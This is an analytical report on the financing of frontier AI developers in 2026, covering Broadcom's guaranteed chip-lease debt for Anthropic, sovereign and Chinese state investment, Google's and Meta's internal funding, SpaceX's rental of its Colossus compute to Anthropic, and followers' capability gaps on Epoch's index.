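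The vehicle's lenders belong to three groups. Two senior groups, which lent $6 billion and $24 billion, have Broadcom's guarantee. A junior group lent $4.5 billion without it and gets paid only after the other two. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or sell the racks. Suppose that happens while the vehicle still owes the full $34.5 billion:

| Racks sell for | Broadcom pays | Senior lenders lose | Junior lenders lose |
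|---|---|---|---|
| $32 billion | Nothing | Nothing | $2.5 billion |
| $15 billion | $15 billion | Nothing | $4.5 billion |
| Nothing | $29 billion | $1 billion | $4.5 billion |

Broadcom's likely loss therefore depends on the resale price of used TPUs, which nobody knows. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA thinks TPUs would be harder than Nvidia's chips to lease to someone else because fewer companies can use TPUs.

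The larger, senior group of lenders earns 5.75% interest and the junior group earns 8.5%. The difference of 2.75 percentage points on $24 billion is $660 million a year. As Epoch AI points out, this figure overstates the value of Broadcom's guarantee because senior lenders also get paid first.

The debt appears in the vehicle's accounts, not Anthropic's. American accounting rules require a company to record a liability for a lease only once the lease begins. Anthropic's leases that hadn't begun rose from about $50 billion in December 2025 to $321 billion in June 2026, so its balance sheet at the end of June greatly understated what it had promised to pay.

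In October, banks and Blackstone agreed to provide $63 billion for a second vehicle. About $43.5 billion is senior debt that Broadcom partly guarantees, according to Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026). The remaining 31% ranks below the senior debt, compared with 13% of the debt in the first deal. Investors seem to have become more willing to lend against Anthropic's rent and the chips alone, but Broadcom may also have wanted to limit its risk.

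Broadcom could have to pay about $43 billion on the second deal. That brings its maximum across the two deals to $72 billion, or nearly seven quarters of operating cash flow at the rate it reported in the spring. The credit-rating agency Moody's considers Broadcom one of the strongest large technology companies but warned that several such deals in a short time would increase Broadcom's risk.

The convertible notes could increase Broadcom's losses. If Anthropic sells notes to Broadcom to pay rent to the vehicles, Broadcom will be lending the money that repays debt it has guaranteed. That might get Anthropic through a bad quarter, but if Anthropic never recovers, Broadcom could lose both what it lent and what it guaranteed.

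### Credit ratings and smaller cloud companies

Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one step below investment grade, according to Zvi. Many insurers and pension funds can buy few or no bonds rated below investment grade, so a guarantee from a stronger company gives Anthropic access to more lenders and lower rates.

The same approach works for buildings. Five project companies borrowed $15.2 billion to build data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity for Anthropic. At one of these data centres, Lake Mariner, the developer TeraWulf is putting up the buildings. Fluidstack, a small cloud company, will rent them, install the equipment and sell the capacity to Anthropic. Google has promised to support the debt if Fluidstack stops paying, and received rights to buy TeraWulf shares in return. Even with this support, Lake Mariner's $3.2 billion of debt carries 7.75% interest, perhaps because lenders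 worry about construction delays.

Anthropic depends on each company in such a chain to find its own financing. If lenders turned down a data-centre builder, Anthropic might not get the capacity even if it could easily pay the rent. Either side can drop $34.9 billion of Lambda's $41.3 billion contract if Lambda doesn't secure the lease on its building in time. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its business could suffer if outside suppliers' compute is "curtailed, repriced, or terminated".

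Epoch AI concludes from these deals that financing is unlikely to limit frontier compute in the near term. Lenders provided almost $50 billion for a construction programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, and Epoch AI notes that they arranged much of the money before revenue rose sharply.

The chip deal makes up about 70% of that money, however, and Broadcom was still looking for financial partners in April, when Anthropic's annualised revenue was above $30 billion. It didn't sign its guarantee until June, when that revenue was already above $47 billion. The data-centre loans are better evidence that lenders will finance a small developer, but Google backed them. A follower without a supplier as strong as Google or Broadcom would probably find it much harder to borrow on this scale.

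### Is the demand real?

Critics of circular financing worry that suppliers are paying for their own sales. Google's signed cloud contracts, for example, came to $462.3 billion in mid-2026, including an undisclosed amount from Anthropic, which Google funds. A shareholder could easily mistake orders like Anthropic's for independent evidence of demand.

Anthropic's results are good evidence against the strongest version of this criticism. By the third quarter of 2026, its customers were paying for almost all of its compute. In 2025 they covered none of it, and investments from Anthropic's suppliers could have paid for most of what it spent with those suppliers.

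OpenAI still depends on investors, but not mainly on Microsoft. It paid Microsoft roughly $17 billion in 2025, more than Microsoft had invested over the whole partnership, so Microsoft's investment can't have funded all of those payments.

Long commitments are harder to defend this way because they depend on future customers. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, argues that suppliers' guarantees may protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the wider financial system. In October 2025 the International Monetary Fund's chief economist thought an AI bust was unlikely to cause a systemic crisis because companies were using little debt to pay for the boom. That reasoning is less reassuring after a year of deals like Broadcom's. In December 2025 the Bank of England cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure spending could exceed $5 trillion over five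 years, with about half coming from outside funding, mostly debt.

In January 2025, US Federal Trade Commission staff raised competition concerns about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the agreements required the developers to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. They warned that this could make it costly for a developer to change suppliers and could leave other AI companies short of compute.

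Anthropic is now trying to depend less on its investors' clouds. Under a plan it calls Anthropic Direct, outside companies provide the land, power and data-centre operations, and Anthropic leases the computing capacity itself. It told investors that money from its listing could give it more choice of equipment and funding sources. A follower with less cash will often have to use the chips of whichever supplier will finance it.

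## Sovereign funds, governments and China's developers

Cloud and chip companies invest in developers partly to win their orders. Governments can invest for reasons that have little to do with profit, so in principle they could keep funding a follower after private investors have given up. It is less clear that they would, because most of the state money in frontier AI so far has come from funds that behave much like private investors.

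### Why a state might pay for AI

Suppose a developer asks $10 billion for shares that everyone expects to be worth only $9 billion in a few years. A pension fund would turn them down, but a government might buy them if the deal also brought it data centres, early access to models, or influence over a company that its army and civil service depend on. In effect, it would be paying $1 billion for those benefits.

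Abu Dhabi fits this description best. VCCircle's *Abu Dhabi's Mubadala overtakes Saudi Arabia's PIF* reports that officials in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) expect AI to give the country economic weight long after demand for oil has ended. Abu Dhabi's main vehicle for investing in AI is MGX, which the sovereign fund Mubadala and the AI company G42 set up in 2024. MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser. China's government has a more pressing reason to want its own developers because it can't count on American companies to sell it their best models.

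Other state funds give more ordinary reasons. Qatar's fund bought into Anthropic because it saw the company as a leader in business AI and coding, according to a person quoted in Semafor's *Qatar invests in Anthropic's record $13B funding round* (2025). GIC, which manages Singapore's foreign reserves, says Anthropic's leadership and technical depth convinced it to invest. Funds that invest for those reasons will probably pull out under the same conditions as a pension fund would.

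Even MGX is becoming more like a private investor. It closed a $49 billion fund in mid-2026, raising the money from pension funds, large institutions and other sovereign funds instead of relying on the emirate (Dina, 2026, *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders*). Those investors expect a return, so MGX would find it hard to use their money to rescue a struggling developer for political reasons.

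State funding can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF) cut its investment by 37% in 2024, from $31.6 billion to $19.9 billion, and its governor said it was concentrating on the domestic economy. A follower that relied on such a fund would be less exposed to stock market sentiment but more exposed to the oil price and the government's domestic plans.

### Stakes in frontier developers

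State-backed investors have joined most of the large funding rounds since 2025, but they rarely publish how much they put in. In the table, "leader" and "follower" describe the developer's position at the time.

| Date | Developer | Size of round | State-backed investors | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Anthropic (follower) | $13 billion | GIC, Qatar Investment Authority | Undisclosed |
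| Early 2026 | xAI (follower) | $20 billion | Humain, MGX | Humain 15% ($3 billion), MGX undisclosed |
| February 2026 | Anthropic (follower) | $30 billion | GIC, MGX | Undisclosed |
| March 2026 | OpenAI (leader) | $122 billion | MGX, Temasek | Together less than about 7% |
| May 2026 | Anthropic (leader) | $65 billion | GIC, MGX, Temasek | Undisclosed |
| June 2026 | DeepSeek (follower) | About $7.6 billion | China's national AI fund | Undisclosed |
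| November 2026 | OpenAI (follower) | $11 billion so far | MGX and other Emirati funds | Undisclosed |
| Late 2026 | DeepSeek (follower) | About $15.7 billion | China Mobile, China Telecom and others | More than 20% (over $3.1 billion) |

PIF backs Humain, a Saudi AI company, and Singapore's government owns Temasek, an investment company. The Kuwait Investment Authority put $6 billion into AI and digital businesses in 2025, but Anthropic (2026) did not name it among the investors in its May round.

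State-backed funds could have provided only a small share of the $122 billion in OpenAI's March round. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank committed $110 billion, according to Nairametrics, and individuals put in more than $3 billion, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI closes USD 122 billion funding round at USD 852 billion valuation*. That leaves less than $9 billion for MGX, Temasek and every other investor. WAM, the Emirati state news agency, still describes MGX as a co-lead in *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX's second board meeting of 2026* (2026), so a fund can co-lead a round while contributing a small part of the money.

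That was MGX's fifth follow-on investment in OpenAI. WAM's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX's first board meeting of 2026* (2026) reports that in the fourth, MGX bought shares from employees, so that money did not pay for compute.

MGX has backed both leaders and followers, with stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Qatar's fund owns shares in Anthropic and xAI. A state that wants a share of AI's eventual value, or good relations with whichever developer wins, has little reason to pick just one. State money narrows the gap between leader and follower only if the follower gets more of it per dollar of revenue. Because the amounts are mostly secret, it's impossible to tell whether MGX has invested that way.

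Humain's $3 billion investment in xAI is the clearest case of state money going to a follower. That sum would pay for about three weeks of the compute OpenAI expects to use in 2026. Nairametrics reports that the stake was due to become shares in SpaceX after its merger with xAI, which would give Humain a holding in rockets and satellites as well as AI.

Developers may also have reasons to refuse. Anthropic at first ruled out Gulf money on moral and national-security grounds but later changed its mind, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026).

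OpenAI's attempt to raise $30 billion in autumn 2026 was the nearest thing to a test of whether states stay when private investors leave. Emirati funds discussed providing up to $10 billion of it, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI in US$30 billion round talks with UAE funds, BlackRock* (2026). Technology shares then fell, and OpenAI cut its target and its price. MGX still took part in the $11 billion that OpenAI secured in November, according to two investors cited in *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026).

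But SoftBank, Coatue and T. Rowe Price also took part. If the Emirati funds had provided the full $10 billion, the others would have put in only $1 billion between them, which seems unlikely. So the Emirati funds still invested, but they did not make up for the private money that OpenAI failed to raise. This is weak evidence about what they would do in an emergency, since OpenAI already had more than $130 billion and could wait.

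### Data centres at home

A developer that sells new shares to a state fund can spend the money on compute anywhere. But if a state pays for a data centre on its own territory, a developer benefits only when it gets to use the chips. That arrangement is closer to a lease, with the state or a company it backs as the landlord.

In May 2025, OpenAI and several partners announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi that G42 would build and OpenAI and Oracle would operate. In such a project, the tenant decides what runs on the chips while its contract lasts, and the owner decides who gets them next. The host government can withhold power or permits, and the United States decides whether the chips may be exported. A follower could get a lot of compute this way without selling shares, but it would depend on both the host government and the United States.

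Some of the capacity in the Gulf will serve local customers. In November 2026, OpenAI signed an agreement with G42 and ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company, to use OpenAI's models throughout ADNOC's business, with computing based in the UAE, according to Habertürk's *OpenAI'ın değeri 1,25 trilyon dolar oldu*. The agreement should bring OpenAI revenue, but the chips that serve ADNOC aren't being used to train OpenAI's next model.

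MGX also invests in data centres abroad. WAM reports that companies in MGX's portfolio expect to have contracted more than 8 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2026. That is more than the 5 to 6 gigawatts forecast by outsiders for either Anthropic or OpenAI, although contracted capacity may take years to build and may be rented to many customers. One project is an AI campus in France with the French developer Mistral and the state investment bank Bpifrance, according to Ya Libnan's *UAE's MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026). Through this project, two states are directly helping a developer that is a long way behind the leaders in revenue.

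The European Union's plan is nominally larger. In July 2026 it invited bids for seven "AI gigafactories" costing €30 billion in total, but only about €1 billion of public money is committed, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock*. If private companies provide most of the other €29 billion, they will presumably want control of most of the capacity.

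The loans behind Anthropic's data centres and chips work out at somewhat less than $45 billion per gigawatt. At that price, even the full €30 billion would probably buy less than one gigawatt across all seven sites, which is little by frontier standards. National compute programmes, which give researchers and local start-ups time on publicly funded machines, are usually smaller still. They may help a country keep its own experts and companies, but they do little for a developer trying to catch up with Anthropic.

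### China as a second capital market

Chinese developers raise most of their money from Chinese investors, and few foreign investors are available to them. State-owned investors worldwide put $4.3 billion into China in 2025, down from $10.3 billion a year earlier, and $131.8 billion into the United States, according to Gulf News' *Sovereign wealth funds pour $66 billion into AI*.

Until 2026, DeepSeek took no outside money. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, funded it through his hedge fund, High-Flyer, much as a rich parent company would. He then accepted outside money to pay for computing capacity and better employee benefits, according to the Reuters reporting in AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b*. DeepSeek also charges very little for its models, so its own earnings are unlikely to cover a large compute bill. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the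 first time* notes that one of its models costs about 35 times less per output token than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

DeepSeek's first round, in June, raised about 51 billion yuan (about $7.6 billion), including about 20 billion yuan from Liang. Newspapers reported in October that a second round was nearing $12 billion. It has since closed at 105.5 billion yuan, or about $15.7 billion, according to World Journal's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄*. That was more than OpenAI had secured in its autumn round.

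While OpenAI was cutting its fundraising target, DeepSeek doubled its own from 50 billion to 100 billion yuan within half a month without lowering its valuation, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek doubles funding round to 100bn yuan as valuation holds steady*. Its valuation before the new money was about 45% higher than in the first round. Many of the investors also hoped to support Chinese models, according to World Journal. If Chinese and American investors lose interest at different times, a follower in China can keep raising money through a slump in the United States, and vice versa.

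DeepSeek sold a stake of about 17% in the second round. Anthropic sold about 8% around its listing and received more than seven times as much money, so DeepSeek had to give up a much larger share of its future profits for each dollar it raised.

DeepSeek gave up very little control, though. Most outside investors in both rounds put their money into a partnership that Liang runs, and they have no votes. Those in the first round also had to keep their shares for five years. The exception was the national AI fund, which invested in DeepSeek directly and kept its voting rights. Tencent, which runs the messaging service WeChat, invested about 10 billion yuan in the first round and got no vote.

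Other state investors had to accept the same terms as everyone else. Some stayed out of the second round because they wouldn't invest through the partnership, but state-owned investors still provided more than a fifth of the money. The investment arm of China Mobile, a state-owned phone company, contributed about 8 billion yuan. The state is therefore an important backer of DeepSeek but not its main one. Private investors wanted more shares than DeepSeek was willing to sell.

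Local governments also fund developers, usually with much smaller sums. In March 2025 Zhipu, a Beijing developer, raised just over 1 billion yuan ($137 million) from investors including two state-backed ones in Hangzhou, which wants to become a centre for AI. HotNews.ro's *Unul dintre „tigrii AI” chinezești obține o finanțare uriașă* reports that Zhipu intended to focus on serving businesses in the surrounding region. OpenAI expects to spend as much as the whole round on compute in one day in 2026. For that amount, a city can get new jobs and services for its companies, even if the developer never reaches the frontier.

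Zhipu and its competitor MiniMax also turned to the stock market, each raising roughly $600 million when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, was preparing a last private round before its own listing at a valuation of $50 billion, according to City News Service's *DeepSeek Nears Massive 100 Billion Yuan Funding Round*. DeepSeek is preparing to list in Shanghai.

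China's biggest technology companies can pay from their other businesses, as Google and Meta do. Alibaba promised in February 2025 to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years on cloud and AI infrastructure, and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, reportedly planned to invest about 160 billion yuan ($23 billion) in 2026. On those plans, the two together would invest about $40 billion a year, less than OpenAI alone expects to spend on compute in 2026. (The comparison is a little unfair to them, because chips that they buy last for several years and OpenAI mostly rents.)

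| Raised from January to November 2026 | $ billions |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 213 |
| OpenAI | 133 |
| DeepSeek, including Liang's own money | 23 |

DeepSeek's total is about a ninth of Anthropic's and less than a fifth of OpenAI's. It would cover OpenAI's compute for five or six months. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs* concludes that the imbalance is beginning to moderate, which is true compared with 2025, when DeepSeek raised nothing from outside. American export controls also limit what the money can buy by restricting sales of the most advanced chips to China.

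### How much sovereign money there is

OpenAI forecasts spending $50 billion on compute in 2026, which is a convenient measure of the yearly cost of staying at the frontier. Most of the amounts below come from the data firm Global SWF, as reported by Gulf News. The figure for MGX comes from NDTV's *OpenAI, Anthropic Backer Raises $49 Billion AI Fund*.

| State money | Amount | Years of OpenAI's 2026 compute bill |
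|---|---|---|
| MGX's planned investment per year | $10 billion | 0.2 |
| State-owned investors' spending on AI and digital businesses, 2025 | $66 billion | 1.3 |
| All investment by the seven main Gulf funds, 2025 | $126 billion | 2.5 |
| All investment by state-owned investors, 2025 | About $293 billion | 5.9 |
| Sovereign funds' total assets | $15 trillion | 300 |

State-owned investors put $66 billion into AI and digital technology in 2025, and only part of it went to model developers. Even the full amount could not have sustained two frontier developers for a year. If compute bills triple again, as OpenAI's did in 2026, $66 billion would last one developer about five months.

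Funds could invest much more than that. Moving 1% of sovereign funds' assets into one developer would provide $150 billion, enough for three years of compute at the 2026 price. Anthropic's commitments, $900.9 billion over many years, equal about 6% of those assets. AsianInvestor's *Sovereign wealth funds post 'explosive' growth in AI investment* puts the assets of all state-owned investors, a wider group, at over $60 trillion. The limit on this funding therefore depends mostly on how much risk governments will accept, at least until compute bills are several times larger.

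No single fund could pay for a frontier developer's compute for long without committing a large part of its wealth. Mubadala has $385 billion, so paying OpenAI's compute bill would use up 13% of its assets in the first year. Qatar's fund plans to invest $500 billion in the United States over ten years, an average of $50 billion a year. At that rate, paying for OpenAI's compute in 2026 would leave it nothing for other US investments that year.

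State-owned investors together hold $2.9 trillion in the UAE and $8.2 trillion in China, so $50 billion is 1.7% of the Emirati total and 0.6% of the Chinese one. Either government could afford to keep one follower at the frontier for several years if it cared enough. But much of this money already has other purposes, such as paying pensions, and neither government has come close to spending $50 billion on a single developer.

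## What well-funded followers got for their money

A follower has to turn money into computing capacity, capacity into good models, and models into sales, whether the money comes from investors or its own earnings. Money helps most with the first step. Anthropic managed all three while it was the follower. Google and Meta have had far more money to spend, and SpaceX has also spent heavily, but their results have been mixed.

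### Advertising profits

Google and Meta pay for AI mainly with profits from advertising. Economists call this an internal capital market, because head office moves money between a company's businesses much as investors move it between companies. Jeremy Stein's *Internal Capital Markets and the Competition for Corporate Resources* (1997) gives a standard account of how such markets work.

A company's head office can take money from a weak project and spend it on a stronger one, which Stein calls "winner-picking". A bank can refuse to lend to the weak project, but it can't redirect that project's money. Suppose an advertising business and an AI business could each raise $50 billion from outside investors, but extra money would earn more in AI. As separate companies, they would invest $50 billion each. A head office in charge of both could put $20 billion into advertising and $80 billion into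 AI, and earn more from the same total.

Head offices can also invest badly. In Stein's model, their managers like running a big company, so they tend to invest money that shareholders would rather have back. They also judge projects less well when they oversee many different kinds. Meta's other shareholders can do little about either problem because Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes. Meta's AI funding is therefore fairly secure as long as he supports it, even if others think he is spending the money badly.

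The companies' results for 2025 show how much they had to spend. The 2026 row gives their plans at the start of that year.

| $ billions | Alphabet | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow, 2025 | 165 | 116 |
| Capital expenditure, 2025 | 91 | 72 |
| Capital expenditure planned for 2026 | 175–185 | 115–135 |

Alphabet and Meta could easily afford their 2025 spending, but their planned spending for 2026 roughly equalled or exceeded their operating cash flow for 2025. Both have borrowed. Alphabet's debt includes 100-year bonds. Meta sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025 and arranged about $27 billion more through a special-purpose vehicle for a data centre in Louisiana. A year later it tried to sell up to $95 billion of shares, seeking money from investors as the start-ups it competes with do.

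Most of this capital expenditure doesn't go to frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025, largely because of its own chips. But its AI lab, Google DeepMind, probably used slightly less compute than OpenAI, which owns hardly any. Google uses some of the rest in its other businesses and rents some to cloud customers, including Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that Google and Meta together own roughly a third of the world's AI compute, but it is unclear how much of that their AI labs can use. Some of the spending also pays for buildings and chips that won't be running until later years.

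Google's spending has at times produced leading models, most recently Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. By June 2026, both Google and Meta were about six points behind the best model on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For Meta, this was something of a recovery from its disappointing Llama 4 models in 2025. It had set up a new lab, Meta Superintelligence Labs, to start again, whereas a start-up might have struggled to raise money for a second attempt.

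There is less evidence on the models they released in autumn 2026. Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a benchmark of professional tax work, requires a model to meet 95% of the marking criteria to pass. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed on 10.8% of attempts, Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 on 6%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 4.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon on 3.2%. The test is narrow and every model failed most attempts, so the results are weak evidence of general ability, but they suggest that Meta can compete with OpenAI on some tasks that businesses might pay for.

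The revenue Google and Meta get from better models is harder to estimate, because part of it comes through search and advertising sales.

### SpaceX and Grok

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, raised $6 billion twice in 2024, about $10 billion in shares and debt in July 2025, and $20 billion in early 2026. It then merged with SpaceX in February 2026, in a deal that valued the combined company at $1.25 trillion, according to Nairametrics' *SpaceX revenue jumps 161% to $14.58 billion* (2026). SpaceX listed on the stock market in June, having sought $75 billion from investors at a valuation of $1.75 trillion, as IBTimes UK's *Why is Anthropic Paying Elon Musk's SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month?* reports.

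SpaceX has been very good at turning money into compute. It built two large data-centre sites, Colossus and Colossus II, in Tennessee and Mississippi. Its computing capacity rose from 0.6 gigawatts in September 2025 to 1.7 gigawatts a year later, according to Gulf News' *SpaceX revenue soars 161% in Q3*. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that before its merger with SpaceX, xAI was the only major independent developer that owned most of the compute it used.

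SpaceX's other businesses pay for only a small part of its AI spending. AI took $16.4 billion of the company's capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (Sriram, 2026). The division that includes the Starlink satellite-internet service had an operating profit of $2.37 billion that quarter, about a seventh as much. Analysts cited in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) expect SpaceX's debt to rise from about $51 billion in 2025 to $350 billion in 2029. So SpaceX, unlike Google, has to get most of the money it gives its AI business from investors, lenders or that business's own customers.

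SpaceX has been much less successful at turning compute into models. In July 2025, Grok 4 scored 147.1 on Epoch's index, the same as OpenAI's o3. Nine months later, a test version of Grok 4.3 scored 148.9. The best model at that time, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, scored 157.9.

Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, which it labels speculative, imply that xAI used between seven and eight times as much computation to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5. GPT-5 came out a month later and scored three points higher. At 15 points for every tenfold increase in training compute, Grok 4 should have scored about 13 points higher than GPT-5.

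SpaceX has released better models since, and Artificial Analysis (2026) included Grok 4.5 in a group of cheap, capable models that came out in July. But Sriram reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still overshadow SpaceX's own AI software, and that SpaceX earns most of its AI revenue by renting out computing capacity.

### The Colossus contract

Much of that rent comes from Anthropic. In May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would use all the capacity of Colossus 1, the first data centre at the Colossus site, and it soon extended the deal to Colossus II. The terms have changed a lot since SpaceX first published them. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared SpaceX's final prospectus from June with Anthropic's filing in October:

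| | SpaceX's prospectus, June | Anthropic's filing, October |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment at full capacity | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion |
| Total if neither side leaves early | About $44–46 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
| End date | May 2029 | During 2029 |
| Earliest date to give notice | After the first three months | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |
| Notice period for either side | 90 days | 90 days |

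The June terms covered about 325,000 Nvidia chips, so Anthropic was to pay roughly $46,000 a year for each. It used the capacity to serve customers who had been hitting usage limits. HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO* reports that Anthropic doubled the five-hour limits on its coding product, Claude Code, for paying subscribers.

According to SpaceX's accounts, one unnamed customer provided 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue, about $5 billion. Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic. If Bloomberg is right, Anthropic provided about two-thirds of SpaceX's AI revenue, and about half of Anthropic's compute spending that quarter went to SpaceX. That spending may have been largely for the expensive short-term capacity behind Anthropic's operating loss.

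SpaceX's investors paid for compute to help a follower compete, and the developer with the most revenue now uses a lot of it. Renting compute to the leader can increase the leader's advantage quickly. Suppose a leader has 200 units of compute and a follower has 100. If the follower rents 30 to the leader, the leader has 230 and the follower has 70, so the ratio between them rises from 2 to 3.3.

SpaceX may have rented out Colossus 1 because it had trouble using the chips itself. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, cites a Bloomberg report that mismatched chips and communication delays made it hard to connect Colossus 1 to SpaceX's other data centres. But SpaceX stated in its filing, quoted by Willison (2026), that it had enough capacity for its own models and was training the next one, Grok 5, at Colossus II. It may instead have built more than it needed and found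 a customer willing to pay well for the rest.

Anthropic could make more money from SpaceX's chips than SpaceX could, and was willing to pay accordingly to rent them. A follower that wants to use its own chips to catch up has to keep turning down offers like this. Refusing becomes more expensive the further its models lag, because it gives up guaranteed rent for an uncertain improvement in its models.

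Rent from Anthropic, the leader, is now helping to pay for SpaceX's data centres and could also help SpaceX catch up later. At full delivery, Anthropic will pay $9.3 billion a quarter, more than half of what SpaceX invested in AI in the third quarter. SpaceX's finance chief expects the whole company's capital expenditure to reach $35–40 billion in the fourth quarter, according to Fakti.bg's *SpaceX beats expectations with $14.6 billion in revenue*. Anthropic's rent would cover about a quarter of that, though not all of the rent is profit.

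SpaceX can also take the chips back. Musk wrote in May that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for a short contract. In June, SpaceX told the US securities regulator that if the agreements ended, it could easily rent the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models. Under the October terms, the agreements could end between about April and June 2027. According to an unconfirmed November account of a meeting between Anthropic and analysts, the deal would not last beyond mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026).

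For now, SpaceX is looking for more customers to rent its computing capacity. It has a computing deal with Google reportedly worth $30 billion. Reflection AI, another developer, pays it $150 million a month, and an unnamed customer agreed in September to pay $1.11 billion a month from December, according to The News International's *SpaceX landed its fourth billion-dollar AI customer* (2026). SpaceX's shareholders may therefore do well out of AI even if Grok never catches up, but that would not narrow the gap between developers.

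### How close the followers are

The leading AI model changes often. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for almost a year after its release in March 2023, but none of the 17 models that have led since then stayed on top for 100 days. Epoch AI found that the median time in the lead was about seven weeks up to June 2026.

This makes the race look closer than it was, because the model that took the lead often replaced another OpenAI model. On Epoch's scores, OpenAI had the best model for all but about six weeks between September 2024 and June 2026. Google led in those weeks, in two spells of roughly three weeks each. Anthropic last had a clear lead in the summer of 2024, so it overtook OpenAI in revenue without leading on this index.

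The table below shows where nine developers stood in June 2026, with points converted to months at the frontier's average pace of 14 points a year. The last column shows each American developer's share of the compute that the five of them were using in December 2025, based on the median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

| Developer | Model | Score | Months behind | Share of the five developers' compute |
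|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | – | 28% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | 0 | 19% |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 5 | 26% |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 154.6 | 6 | 16% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | 7 | – |
| Zhipu | GLM-5.2 | 152.7 | 7 | – |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 151.4 | 8 | – |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 149.7 | 10 | – |
| SpaceX | Grok 4.3 Beta | 148.9 | 11 | 10% |

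The scores are uncertain by several points, so small differences in rank mean little. GPT-5.5 Pro is a more expensive version of GPT-5.5, which scored 158.6. If the comparison used the ordinary version instead, Anthropic would be ahead and everyone else would be about two months closer.

The compute estimates are even rougher. Google DeepMind could have had between 1.0 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents, a range that runs from well behind OpenAI to well ahead of it. The shares have probably changed substantially in 2026. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Part of SpaceX's new capacity is for tenants.

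Differences in compute could explain some of these gaps. At 15 points per tenfold increase in compute, SpaceX would be about 7 points behind OpenAI, Meta about 4, Anthropic 2 or 3, and Google less than 1. The actual gaps were 12 points for SpaceX, nearly 7 for Meta and 6 for Google, while Anthropic was almost level. The three developers with parent companies therefore got less out of their compute than OpenAI, and Anthropic got more. This comparison probably understates the three companies' shortfall, because OpenAI used about half of its compute to serve customers in 2025.

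Chinese developers' results are harder to explain by compute. Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world's leading AI computing power at the end of 2025, less than any one of the top American cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. They can also rent chips abroad. Even so, Alibaba, Zhipu, Moonshot and DeepSeek were all ahead of SpaceX in June, and Alibaba was less than two months behind Meta.

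Many of the Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average, with an average gap of 8 points. At the usual pace of improvement, 8 points would take nearly seven months, so the lag depends on how one measures it. GLM-5.2 fits the longer figure, since Google had passed its score seven months earlier. In October, Epoch AI put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

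Chinese developers' models are only a few months behind, but their revenue is much further behind. China's six leading AI companies earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Low prices and a separate home market explain part of the gap, so it doesn't cleanly measure how much customers care about a seven-month lag. But it shows that a follower can be good at turning compute into models and still have little revenue to buy more compute.

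### Why followers stay close

There are several possible reasons why the gaps have stayed this small, and the evidence for each is patchy.

Money must be part of the explanation, since Anthropic, xAI and Meta could not have paid for their compute from AI revenue. The five American developers also rank in the same order on the index as they do by compute, except that Google and Anthropic are in reverse order. But money can't be the main factor, because SpaceX was behind four Chinese developers that had far less of it.

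Copying would help explain the Chinese results. A follower can read published research, study open-weight models, or train its own model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. OpenAI claimed in January 2025 to have evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Copying is much cheaper than discovering everything independently, but a developer that only copies can't take the lead, which Google has done twice. Copying also doesn't explain why SpaceX, which could presumably copy as easily as DeepSeek, got so much less for its money.

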